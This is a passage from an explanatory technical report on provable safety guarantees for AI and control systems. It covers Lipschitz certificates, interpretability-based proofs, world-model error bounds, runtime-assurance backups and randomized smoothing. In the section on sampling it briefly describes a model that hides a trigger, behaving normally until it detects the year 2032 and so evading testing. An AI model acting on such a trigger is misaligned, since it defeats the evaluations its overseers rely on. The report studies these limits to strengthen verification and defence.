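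Such a certificate would be useful for a filter, since people can misspell words to get past one. But one edit can turn "the gun is now loaded" into "the gun is not loaded". A classifier that has to tell whether the gun is loaded must change its answer, so stability within one edit would be a fault. For images, the usual radii are small enough that no change within them alters what a person sees, but no such radius exists for text in general.

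Language models also write answers one token at a time, and a bound on L only limits how much the scores for the next token can change. If the top two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change to the input can reverse their order, and the model then continues from different text. Certifying a 500-token answer would require a large enough gap between the top two scores at every step. If the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, its answer can vary even when the input stays the same.

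The biggest problem is that stability doesn't guarantee harmlessness. A model that responds to every request with the same malware has L = 0 and an unlimited certified radius, but a helpful model has to respond differently to "How can I make chlorine gas?" and "How can I avoid making chlorine gas?" L is useful for safety only with a score that measures harm and a limit for that score.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

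A global bound on L uses very little information about what a network has learned. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the algorithm a trained network carries out, and knowing it can shorten a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this on very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one attention layer and, by the dimensions given, about 8,000 parameters.

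They trained 151 such models from different random starting points, wrote 102 proof strategies and tried each strategy on every model. They also checked the approach on 604 more models that took a different quantity of numbers as input. Each proof gives a lower bound on a model's average accuracy over all possible inputs, whereas a certificate for an image covers only that image and its neighbourhood. The bound doesn't show which inputs the model gets right.

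The models' attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so 13 gets about 40 times as much weight as 10. The models then copy the number with the most weight to the output.

With four numbers there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention computes an average. If the model outputs the largest number when it appears with each smaller number separately, it also does so when the smaller numbers are mixed. So it is enough to check inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last one in the list, and one other. The computation this proof requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

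Still shorter proofs replace the model's matrices by simpler ones and bound the error. The table shows the average results for the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid the cubic step | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick described below | 2 million | 34.9% |
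| Avoid the cubic step and simplify one more matrix | 2 million | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. That is an excellent tradeoff, but the difference matters for a safety guarantee. The proof allows for about 787,000 wrong answers, while the models give about 13,000 on average. The proofs that need the least computation use another 16 times less, but they guarantee far lower accuracy.

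Like interval arithmetic, a proof that takes the minimum of each term separately doesn't account for how the terms cancel. Gross and colleagues reduce this error with an averaging trick, which moves the average part of one term into the other before taking the minima, so that most of the cancellation happens first. Knowing where this will help requires understanding the model. In their experiment, the trick doubled the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

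The results also support using such proofs to grade explanations. One simplification assumes that a certain matrix has a single dominant pattern. Models that fit this assumption more closely tended to have higher proved accuracy, even among proofs of the same length.

### Small errors that nobody can explain

The matrix with the dominant pattern is the product of four learned matrices. In the product, the main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest causes little error. To avoid the time it takes to compute the product, Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the four matrices separately. The errors were small, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy they could prove was trivial.

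This happens because a proof has to allow for the worst case it can't rule out. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but if the proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for 1. Errors multiply when they pass through several layers, so the gap between the typical error and the bound grows much faster. Newhouse and colleagues' bound of 10^264 is so large for the same reason. It allows for lengths all growing at once, which apparently doesn't happen.

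Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why the errors in a network don't accumulate. If they are right, better interpretability will not be enough to shorten worst-case proofs. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical errors instead. Their evidence comes from a single toy task, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

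With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and texts of ten tokens, trying every text would mean checking about 10^47 of them, while the cubic method would take on the order of 10^16 operations, which a modern GPU can do in minutes. But the argument about three different numbers applies only to transformers that consist of a single attention layer. Language models have dozens of layers, including ordinary ones with activation functions between the attention layers.

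Later work has extended the method to some of these missing parts, still on small mathematical tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) examines networks that learn to combine the elements of a group, for example two rearrangements of five objects. Researchers had published conflicting explanations of how such networks work. The paper offers a new explanation and turns both it and an earlier one into proofs. The new explanation gives tighter bounds with less computation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains how a layer of ReLU neurons, which earlier explanations had treated as a black box, adds numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2.

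In July 2024, Quinn Dougherty, who writes the newsletter *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, called Gross and colleagues' work a big leap forward. He also noted that no proof assistant had checked the proofs, and that guaranteed safe AI is more concerned with verifying models' outputs than the models themselves. The tasks also have a ready-made specification, accuracy, because every list of numbers has a largest one and every sum has a correct result. For a chatbot, someone would first have to define the correct answer to every prompt.

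## How fast do errors in the world model grow?

A proof needs a world model to show what a controller's output will do to an aircraft or a power station, even if the bound on that output is perfect. No world model is exact. Dalrymple and colleagues' formula (1 − ε)^n covers a model that is occasionally wrong. If a model is slightly wrong all the time, the guarantee depends on how quickly the small errors add up.

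### The Grönwall bound

Let x be the state of the real system, which changes at the rate f(x), and let y be the state the model predicts, which changes at the rate g(y). Both start at the same point. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and that f and g never differ by more than ε for the same state. The gap between x and y then grows at a rate of at most

‖f(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − g(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ + ε.

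The ε is the new error that the model adds at each moment. The other term comes from old errors: once the model has the wrong state, it also predicts the wrong movement. The gap grows at most like a savings account with an interest rate of L and steady deposits of ε, so after time t it is no larger than

(ε/L) · (e^{Lt} − 1).

This is the Grönwall bound. Suppose the specification tolerates an error of 1. The table shows how long the bound stays below 1.

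| L | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 time units | 46 time units |
| 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

With L = 1, reducing the model error ε tenfold extends the guarantee from 4.6 to 6.9 time units, and each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3. Covering 100 units would require an ε of about 4 × 10^−44, which is too small to measure. Keeping the original ε and reducing L to 0.1 extends the guarantee from 4.6 to 24 units.

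No tighter bound follows from L and ε alone, because some systems reach this one. If the real system follows f(x) = x + 0.01, the model uses g(y) = y, and both start at 0, the model predicts that the state will stay at 0, but the real state reaches 1 after 4.6 time units. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's ordinary variation. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach is best suited to domains "not dominated by chaotic dynamics". Dickson's claim that guarantees can cover only short periods is right for chaotic systems.

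### Errors that stay small for ever

L limits how fast two nearby states can move relative to each other, but it doesn't determine whether they move apart or together. Let x be the difference in temperature between a cup of coffee and the room, and suppose f(x) = −x. This function has L = 1, as in the last example, but the temperatures of two cups converge. Old errors shrink in the same way, so the gap between the model and the coffee never exceeds ε. If f(x) = −1000x, L is 1,000 and the gap never exceeds ε/1000, so here a larger L makes the prediction better.

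A one-sided constant captures this difference. It is the smallest μ for which

(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ μ · ‖x − y‖² for all x and y,

where the norm is Euclidean and the dot between the brackets is the dot product. μ is never larger than L, and it can replace L in the Grönwall bound. If μ is negative, the system is contracting and the error stays below ε/|μ| for ever. If μ is 0, the error grows at most in proportion to time, so with ε = 0.01 it takes at least 100 time units to reach 1.

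Conserved quantities can also limit how large the error gets. The frictionless spring from Omohundro's example conserves energy, so its weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from the resting position. If the model has the stiffness slightly wrong and predicts swings that are slightly too fast, the weight will eventually be at one end when the model puts it at the other. The prediction is then wrong by about 20 centimetres, but it can't get much worse, and a specification that limits only the distance from the resting position still holds. This protection can fail if the model leaves out a small push that adds energy on every swing, as when someone pushes a child on a playground swing. The proof has to rule out such pushes or show that friction removes the energy fast enough.

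Feedback is the most useful of these mechanisms because engineers can add it. Let x be the tilt of a pole that tends to fall over, with f(x) = x + u, where u is the controller's push. Without a push, a model error of 0.01 can tip the pole to a tilt of 1 in 4.6 time units. If the controller measures the tilt and sets u = −3x, then f(x) = −2x, and the same model error can never tip the pole by more than 0.005. But L has risen from 1 to 2, so the ordinary Grönwall bound now reaches 1 after 2.7 time units instead of 4.6, even though the controller keeps the pole closer to upright.

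How tightly feedback can limit the tilt depends on the sensors. If they can be wrong by 0.01, the limit rises from 0.005 to 0.02. The Grönwall bound still determines how often the controller has to read the sensors. If the pole gets no push for one time unit after a reading accurate to 0.01, the predicted tilt can be wrong by up to 0.044 by the end of that time.

### Replacing time by states

For a system with complicated dynamics, a certificate function can prove that feedback works. A Lyapunov function V is 0 at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the system can take, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For the controlled pole, V = x² works. With a model error of at most ε, V changes at a rate of at most

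−4x² + 2ε|x|,

which is negative whenever |x| is above ε/2. The tilt therefore keeps shrinking until it is close to 0.005, whatever the model error does within its limits.

This proof checks the direction of movement at each state rather than predicting a path, so a guarantee for a decade takes no more work than a guarantee for a second. But the condition has to hold at every state in the region, so the difficulty is the number of states to check.

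According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), engineers usually construct Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the system's physical energy. When the controller is a neural network, there may be no convenient formula, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. In the usual procedure, described in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), training makes the conditions hold on a sample of states, and a verifier then has to prove that they hold on all states.

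One way to do this is to test a grid of states and let a Lipschitz constant cover the gaps, as in the earlier example with barrier functions. If the tested quantity stays below its limit by a margin m at every grid point and has Lipschitz constant L in the maximum norm, each point covers a cube with sides of 2m/L. When each of d state variables ranges from 0 to 1, covering the whole region takes about

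(L/2m)^d

points. With L = 10 and m = 0.5, this is 10^d. Four state variables take 10,000 points, which a computer that checks a million points per second finishes in a hundredth of a second. Ten variables take 10^10 points and almost three hours, and twenty take 10^20 points and three million years.

The exponent also applies to any improvement in L. In ten dimensions, halving L or doubling the margin reduces the number of points by a factor of 2^10 = 1,024. With a single state variable, either change only halves it. The tighter bounds on L that seemed to gain little for a single image can therefore determine whether a grid check is feasible.

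### From a pendulum to six dimensions

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies grid checks to controllers that learn while they operate. The method splits the dynamics into a known part and an unknown model error, which it estimates from measurements, with a margin of uncertainty at each state. The controller may explore only states from which the current proof shows it can return to the target. New measurements reduce the uncertainty, which lets the proof cover a larger region.

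Their certificate has to decrease at every step by more than L times the grid spacing, where

L = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_V.

Here L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. If the state changes by 1, the policy's action changes by up to L_π. The dynamics can multiply the combined change in state and action by up to L_f, and the certificate can multiply the result by up to L_V. The last term accounts for the change in the certificate's value at the current state.

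Under this formula, a loose bound on the policy network increases the number of grid points needed. With L_V = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 10, L is 35. If the policy's true constant is 10 but the best available bound is 100, L has to be 305, and a four-dimensional grid needs almost 6,000 times as many points.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, with two state variables, the angle and the speed of rotation. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, but the controller collected 50 measurements and enlarged its safe region without letting the pendulum fall. The guarantee in this experiment is weaker than the one in their theorem, which sets the margin at each state to the model's estimated uncertainty there multiplied by a prescribed factor. That factor makes the margins too wide for efficient learning, so the researchers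 used 2 instead. The stated confidence then applies to each state separately, while stability requires the condition to hold at all states at once. They also acknowledge that the grid suffers from the "curse of dimensionality" and suggest making it finer only where necessary.

Many systems are also subject to random disturbances, so a proof can only bound the probability of failure. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for this case. It proves that the system will reach a goal without first entering an unsafe region, with at least a chosen probability ρ and with no time limit. The certificate V is never negative and meets three conditions:

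- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches the goal or V reaches 1/(1 − ρ), V falls on average at every step by at least some fixed amount.

This works for the same reason that a gambler who starts with £1, can't borrow, and plays only games that lose money on average has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching £100. Likewise, a system with ρ = 0.99 has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state, where V is at least 100.

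For ρ = 99.9999 per cent, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If they are 0.5 apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least about 2 million, so the grid has to be extremely fine. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, trained a network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as 28. In one of their examples, with ρ = 99.99 per cent, the new condition allows a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

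They also tighten the bounds on the networks' own constants. One of their examples is a small network,

f(x, y) = ReLU(4x − y) + 2 · ReLU(y − x),

for which they measure the length of a change by adding up the absolute changes in the inputs. In this norm, the product bound is 5 · 2 = 10. It treats both neurons as if they counted twice in the output, though only the second one does. If each neuron gets its correct weight, x can change the output at a rate of at most 4 + 2 = 6 and y at a rate of at most 1 + 2 = 3, so the bound falls to 6. This amounts to the rescaling of neurons that also tightens the product bound in the Euclidean norm.

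The second improvement splits ReLU(u) into half of u plus half of |u|. If u replaces ReLU(u), the network is linear, so the effects of the two neurons can cancel, leaving 2x + y, which has a constant of 2. For the |u| part, the bound is still 6. The average of 2 and 6 is 4, which is the network's true constant.

Their method takes 0.2 seconds to compute a bound for the networks in the experiments. A competing solver's first bounds were 40 per cent larger on average, and it usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a tighter bound than theirs. Speed matters because the certificate changes whenever the verifier finds a counterexample, and each new version needs a new bound.

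The table compares these results with those in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which uses α,β-CROWN instead of a grid and a Lipschitz constant. The times from Badings and colleagues include training the certificate, while the others are for verification only.

| Work | System | State variables | What the proof establishes | Time |
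|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | Four control tasks | 2 | Safe arrival with 99.9999% probability | 42 s to 3 min |
| Badings and colleagues | Triple integrator | 3 | Safe arrival with 99.9999% probability | 8 min |
| Badings and colleagues | Planar robot | 3 | Safe arrival with 99.99% probability | 7 min |
| Badings and colleagues | A preliminary test | 4 | Safe arrival with 99.99% probability, in 5 of 10 runs | up to 90 min |
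| Li and colleagues | Six control tasks | 2 | Return to a small region around the target | 3 to 4 s |
| Li and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | Return to a small region around the target | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | The drone never leaves a certain region | 58 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Drone in three dimensions | 12 | No proof | none |

Because of the logarithm, proving a stricter probability takes surprisingly little extra computation. For a pendulum, Badings and colleagues needed 77 seconds to prove a probability of 80 per cent and 137 seconds to prove 99.9999 per cent. Their version of the earlier method took 12 minutes for 80 per cent and ran out of time at 90 per cent. Adding state variables still takes a lot of computation. Their guarantees also assume that the equations of motion and the distribution of the disturbances are exact, and they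 leave errors in the dynamics to future work. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model is wrong, a proof that allows one failure in a million provides much less assurance.

On the tasks with two state variables, α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, the solver researchers had often used before. But α,β-CROWN took about 20,000 times longer with four variables than with two. If adding two more variables increased the time by the same factor, the full proof for the flat drone would take about 49 years. This is a rough extrapolation from different systems, but it fits what Li and colleagues did. For that drone, they proved only that it can't cross the boundary of a region, which meant checking a very thin shell of states.

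Part of the difficulty is specific to continuous time, where the condition contains the product of the certificate's slope and the system's rate of change, and linear bounds on products are loose. The competition's questions about a similar drone were easier in several ways. Kaulen and colleagues explain that each question covers only a randomly chosen ring of states, where V lies between two values, and that the small network imitating the drone contains only ReLU neurons.

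For the drone with 12 variables, an attack still found states that violated the condition. Li and colleagues simulated more than a million flights and all of them reached the target, but this doesn't prove that the drone would reach it from every state.

Progress since then has been modest. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) reports certificates for a standard random process with three to five variables, where an earlier method found none. Its controllers have two state variables and a proved probability of 95 per cent. For guarantees without a time limit, *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) notes that a certificate that doesn't change over time may need a large network, but verifiers can handle only simple ones. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) still lists poor scaling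 to higher dimensions as a weakness of many earlier methods.

### Proving only that a backup can take over

The simplex design leaves the capable controller unverified but adds a simpler backup controller and a decision module that switches to the backup while it can still keep the system safe. The design dates from the 1990s, and in its classic form engineers certify the backup and the decision module in advance, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground, in which the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft level and pulls up.

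For example, suppose that a neural network drives a car at 20 metres per second, and that a backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The network's next command is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second. The car would move 2 metres, reach 20.3 metres per second and then need 41.2 metres to stop, so the decision module can allow the command if the road is clear for at least 43.2 metres. The module needs a sound lower bound on braking, but not the network's Lipschitz constant or any prediction of what the network will do next. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 84.4 metres of clear road instead.

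Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this design to answer the objection that guarantees cover only short periods. She explains that the verifier only has to show, at least two steps ahead, that the backup controller could still recover. This is correct for the advanced controller, but the backup has to keep the system safe for as long as it remains in charge. The proof therefore still has to cover a long period, although for a simpler controller, which is often much easier to verify.

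She refers to a variant called the black-box simplex architecture, by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They point out that engineers can compute a safe backup and switching rule directly if the dynamics and the limits on the state are linear, but that no direct method exists for other systems. Their variant therefore doesn't verify the backup controller in advance either. At each step, it works as follows:

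1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan that begins with this command and ends in a state where the system can stay safe for ever. A car might pull over and stop, and a group of aircraft might fly in circles that never cross.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan against the world model. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command.
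4. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored earlier.

If the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one, because the module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan. Both controllers can be wrong without causing an accident. A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the advanced controller would never act.

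Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated F-16 aircraft, using neural networks from the ACAS Xu prototype as the backup controller. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,602 feet apart. In the largest test, 15 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle. The networks alone caused a collision, but with the module the smallest distance between aircraft was 1,500.5 feet, and the required minimum was 1,500.

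That test has 240 state variables, 20 times as many as the drone for which nobody found a proof. It is feasible because the module follows only one path from the present state, while a certificate has to cover every state in a region. But the module has to repeat its check during the flight. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so simulating a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another takes about 16 seconds. The system picks a new command every two seconds, so it would need faster code or several processors.

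A single simulated path also proves safety only if the model is exact. Requiring 1,500 feet instead of 500 leaves 1,000 feet for model errors, but Mehmood and colleagues don't prove that the errors stay within that margin. They did include uncertainty in a second experiment with seven simulated robots. The module computed every position each robot could reach, which took about two milliseconds for 28 state variables. The dynamics were linear, which makes this computation much easier than it would be for aircraft.

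The sets of possible positions grew over time because a stored plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't react to sensor measurements. An uncertainty of 0.1 in a robot's speed adds 0.36 to the uncertainty in its position after 12 steps of 0.3 time units. If the system is unstable without feedback, the uncertainty would grow exponentially, as in the Grönwall bound. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that the plan could instead end in a small region where a simple feedback controller provably keeps the system stable. A certificate for such a region can be much easier to find than one for every state the system might visit.

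Another option is to put a time limit on the whole deployment. In a passage quoted in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI system could run for a fixed period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless it has passed verification again. A shorter period is easier to verify but leaves less time for the next proof. If verification takes 21 hours, as it did for the pole on a cart, a newly trained controller can't replace the old one until those 21 hours have passed.

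All these designs need a state in which the system can safely stay. A car can stop by the roadside, but shutting down an electricity grid is itself harmful, so a grid's backup has to keep balancing supply and demand. A backup also cannot reverse some actions. Once a laboratory has posted a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer, no controller can retrieve it, so the check before posting has to cover everything the customer might do with it.

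## Is a probabilistic guarantee cheaper than a worst-case one?

If nobody can prove that a failure is impossible, an operator may settle for showing that it is very unlikely. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in principle, since level 9 of their scale for verifiers is a sound bound on the probability of failure. Such a bound can take far less work than a worst-case proof, but its value depends on who chooses the inputs.

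### Three billion trials

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and we test it on n inputs drawn independently at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. If we do see none, we can rule out every p for which that chance is below 5 per cent. This leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with 95 per cent confidence (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20). Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion therefore takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the limit rises to 4.7/n, and the tester needs 4.7 billion.

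Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes only 2.3 times as many trials, but each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many.

The formula doesn't depend on the system's size, its number of inputs or its Lipschitz constant. A language model with a trillion parameters needs as many trials as a network with 300 neurons, though each trial costs more. At a tenth of a cent per trial, 3 billion trials cost $3 million, which a large company could afford. Somebody also has to recognise the failures, and if an automated judge misses half of them, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

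The bound holds only for the distribution that the test inputs came from. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a model would pass 3 billion trials that all look like 2026.

More trials can compensate for smaller changes. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 3k/n, so an operator who expects demand to shift by a factor of 2 can run twice as many trials. But an attacker can make k enormous. Suppose a model fails on only one of the roughly 10^47 possible texts of ten tokens. Random testing will almost certainly miss that text, but an attacker who knows it can send it every time. Sampling is therefore a reasonable basis for trusting a machine that sorts parcels, but not a filter that criminals are trying to get past.

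### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing also relies on random trials, but it protects against attackers who can make only small changes to an input. It starts with any classifier f. To classify an image x, we make many copies of it, add random noise to every pixel of each copy, and run f on all of them. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give a noisy copy.

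Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the certified radius of g. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each input. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For example, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. With two classes, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose f labels the noisy copies of x "cat" with a probability of at least p, which is above ½. An attacker who changes x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
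2. We know nothing else about f, so we have to assume that its "cat" region is the one that loses the most probability when the cloud moves. How much more or less likely a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ. In the worst case, f therefore gives the label "cat" up to some flat boundary across that direction, and "dog" beyond it.
3. For the "cat" side to have probability p, the boundary must be at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
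4. After the attack, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by the length of δ. "Cat" still gets more than half of the probability as long as the centre hasn't reached the boundary.

The label of g is therefore the same for every change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't justify a larger radius, because f might be the worst case from step 2.

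Smoothing also divides a margin by a Lipschitz constant. The margin is Φ⁻¹(p), which as a function of the image has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any f. This bound comes from the noise and doesn't have to be computed from the weights, so smoothing works for networks of any size and design.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated from samples. If all n noisy copies get the same label, then p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. This is the same reasoning as for the 3/n rule. With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, p is at least 0.99993, and the largest radius anyone can certify is

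σ · Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/100,000)) ≈ 3.81σ.

With 100,000 samples and an allowed chance of a false certificate (α) of one in a thousand, the certified radius can't exceed 3.81σ, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label and so has an infinite true radius. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million samples, and 6σ about 7 billion. Lowering α to one in a billion, with the same 100,000 samples, only reduces the limit to 3.53σ.

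The guarantee applies to g, not f. A tiny change may still fool f, so an operator who certifies g but then runs f once per image to save time has no guarantee. The operator can't run g exactly and has to approximate it by taking a vote among f's labels for a limited number of noisy copies of the image. In Cohen and colleagues' procedure, the vote returns a label other than g's with probability at most α, and it abstains when the result is too close. An attacker can exploit this by altering an image to make the vote close. A malware filter can block any file it abstains on, but a car that abstains on a road sign has failed to recognise it.

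### What smoothing costs

Cohen and colleagues applied smoothing to ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with these results for Euclidean radii:

| Radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

The paper also reports 19 per cent for a radius of 2 and gives the noise level as 0.5. But 100,000 samples at that noise level can't certify a radius above 1.91, so this result probably belongs to a noise level of 1.

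Randomized smoothing, which accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate, can certify many more images than a Lipschitz network. At a radius of 1, the best Lipschitz network of 2026 certifies 22.4 per cent of ImageNet images, with 2 billion parameters. Smoothing reached 37 per cent seven years earlier with a far smaller network. The smoothing figure comes from only 500 images and could be off by about 4 points, but the gap is about 15 points.

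Smoothing requires more computation for every query than a Lipschitz network, which certifies an image in a single run. Certifying one image with smoothing took 100,000 runs and 110 seconds on one graphics card, so a million images would take three and a half years at that speed. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies but abstained on 12 per cent of images, a rate that fell to 1 per cent with 10,000 copies.

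*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, describes this type of worst-case analysis as the best-performing way to certify smoothed classifiers. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation by replacing much of the sampling with a formula, and reports certification almost ten times as fast. On CIFAR-10, it reports a certified accuracy of 84.3 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1 per cent at a radius of 3, with the radius measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the input. The best earlier results it lists are 69.8 and 29.2 per cent.

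These numbers need some caution because the formula treats the network as linear near each image, and a real network is only approximately linear there. The radius is proven only if the method also bounds the error of that approximation. A loss of 8 points of accuracy is also surprisingly small for a sixfold increase in radius.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to detecting attacks in network traffic, where the opponents are real. In four tests, certified accuracy was between 59 and 82 per cent, while the smoothed detector withstood between 91 and 100 per cent of the attacks. The paper attributes the gap to cautious statistics, since each certificate used only 200 samples. But the gap also exists because the attacks were designed against a different model, which usually makes them weaker, and because the second figure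 counts only traffic that the detector had classified correctly before the attack. The results are consistent with the certificates, but they don't show how far the true radius extends beyond the certified one.

### Many inputs, small changes

The formula for R doesn't contain the number of inputs, so in the Euclidean norm smoothing doesn't automatically get worse for larger images. Cohen and colleagues add that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, which allows a larger σ.

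For a colour photograph with 150,528 inputs, a maximum-norm guarantee against changes of up to eight brightness steps in every input requires a Euclidean radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the noise level σ must then be at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white. Hardly any classifier could recognise a photograph under that much noise.

A different kind of noise does not avoid this if the noise is independent for each input. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) mentions negative results for smoothing, and one such limit is easy to derive. Suppose the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation s, and an attacker adds ε to every input. Averaging over all d inputs reduces the noise's standard deviation to s/√d but leaves the attacker's change at ε. If ε is 10s/√d, a classifier that uses only the average can put its boundary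 halfway between the original and altered averages. It then gives at least 96 per cent of the noisy originals one label and at least 96 per cent of the noisy altered images another. A certificate that assumes nothing about f has to allow for this classifier. So when p is 96 per cent, no independent noise can certify a maximum-norm radius above 10s/√d, or 0.026s for the photograph. Certifying a larger radius requires information about f, which would remove the main attraction of smoothing, that it needs no such information.

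An operator can rely on smoothing against an attacker whose changes are small in the certificate's norm, but R doesn't limit someone who replaces the whole image.

### Estimates without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, wants to estimate failure rates too low to measure by sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10^−18. Estimating each condition separately takes about 3 million samples in total, whereas waiting for the catastrophe itself would take about 10^18.

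The probability is 10^−18 only if the three conditions are independent. If they have a common cause and always occur together, it is 10^−6, a trillion times higher. ARC doesn't require a proof of independence. It presumes that quantities are unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to be related, so its result is an estimate rather than a bound. The advantage is that ARC can then assume that small unexplained errors, like those that spoiled some of Gross and colleagues' proofs, mostly cancel.

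In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random texts of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and English words. The models always output the highest-scoring token, and each method had to estimate how often that would be a particular rare token. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion texts to find the true frequencies, then picked tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would usually have returned 0.

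They compared two approaches:

- Importance sampling searches for texts that produce the token and draws them more often than normal. If it draws a text 1,000 times as often, it counts each hit as a thousandth. The estimate is right on average, but it is 0 if the search finds nothing.
- Activation extrapolation looks at the activations just before the output. The main version splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4 billion artificial ones.

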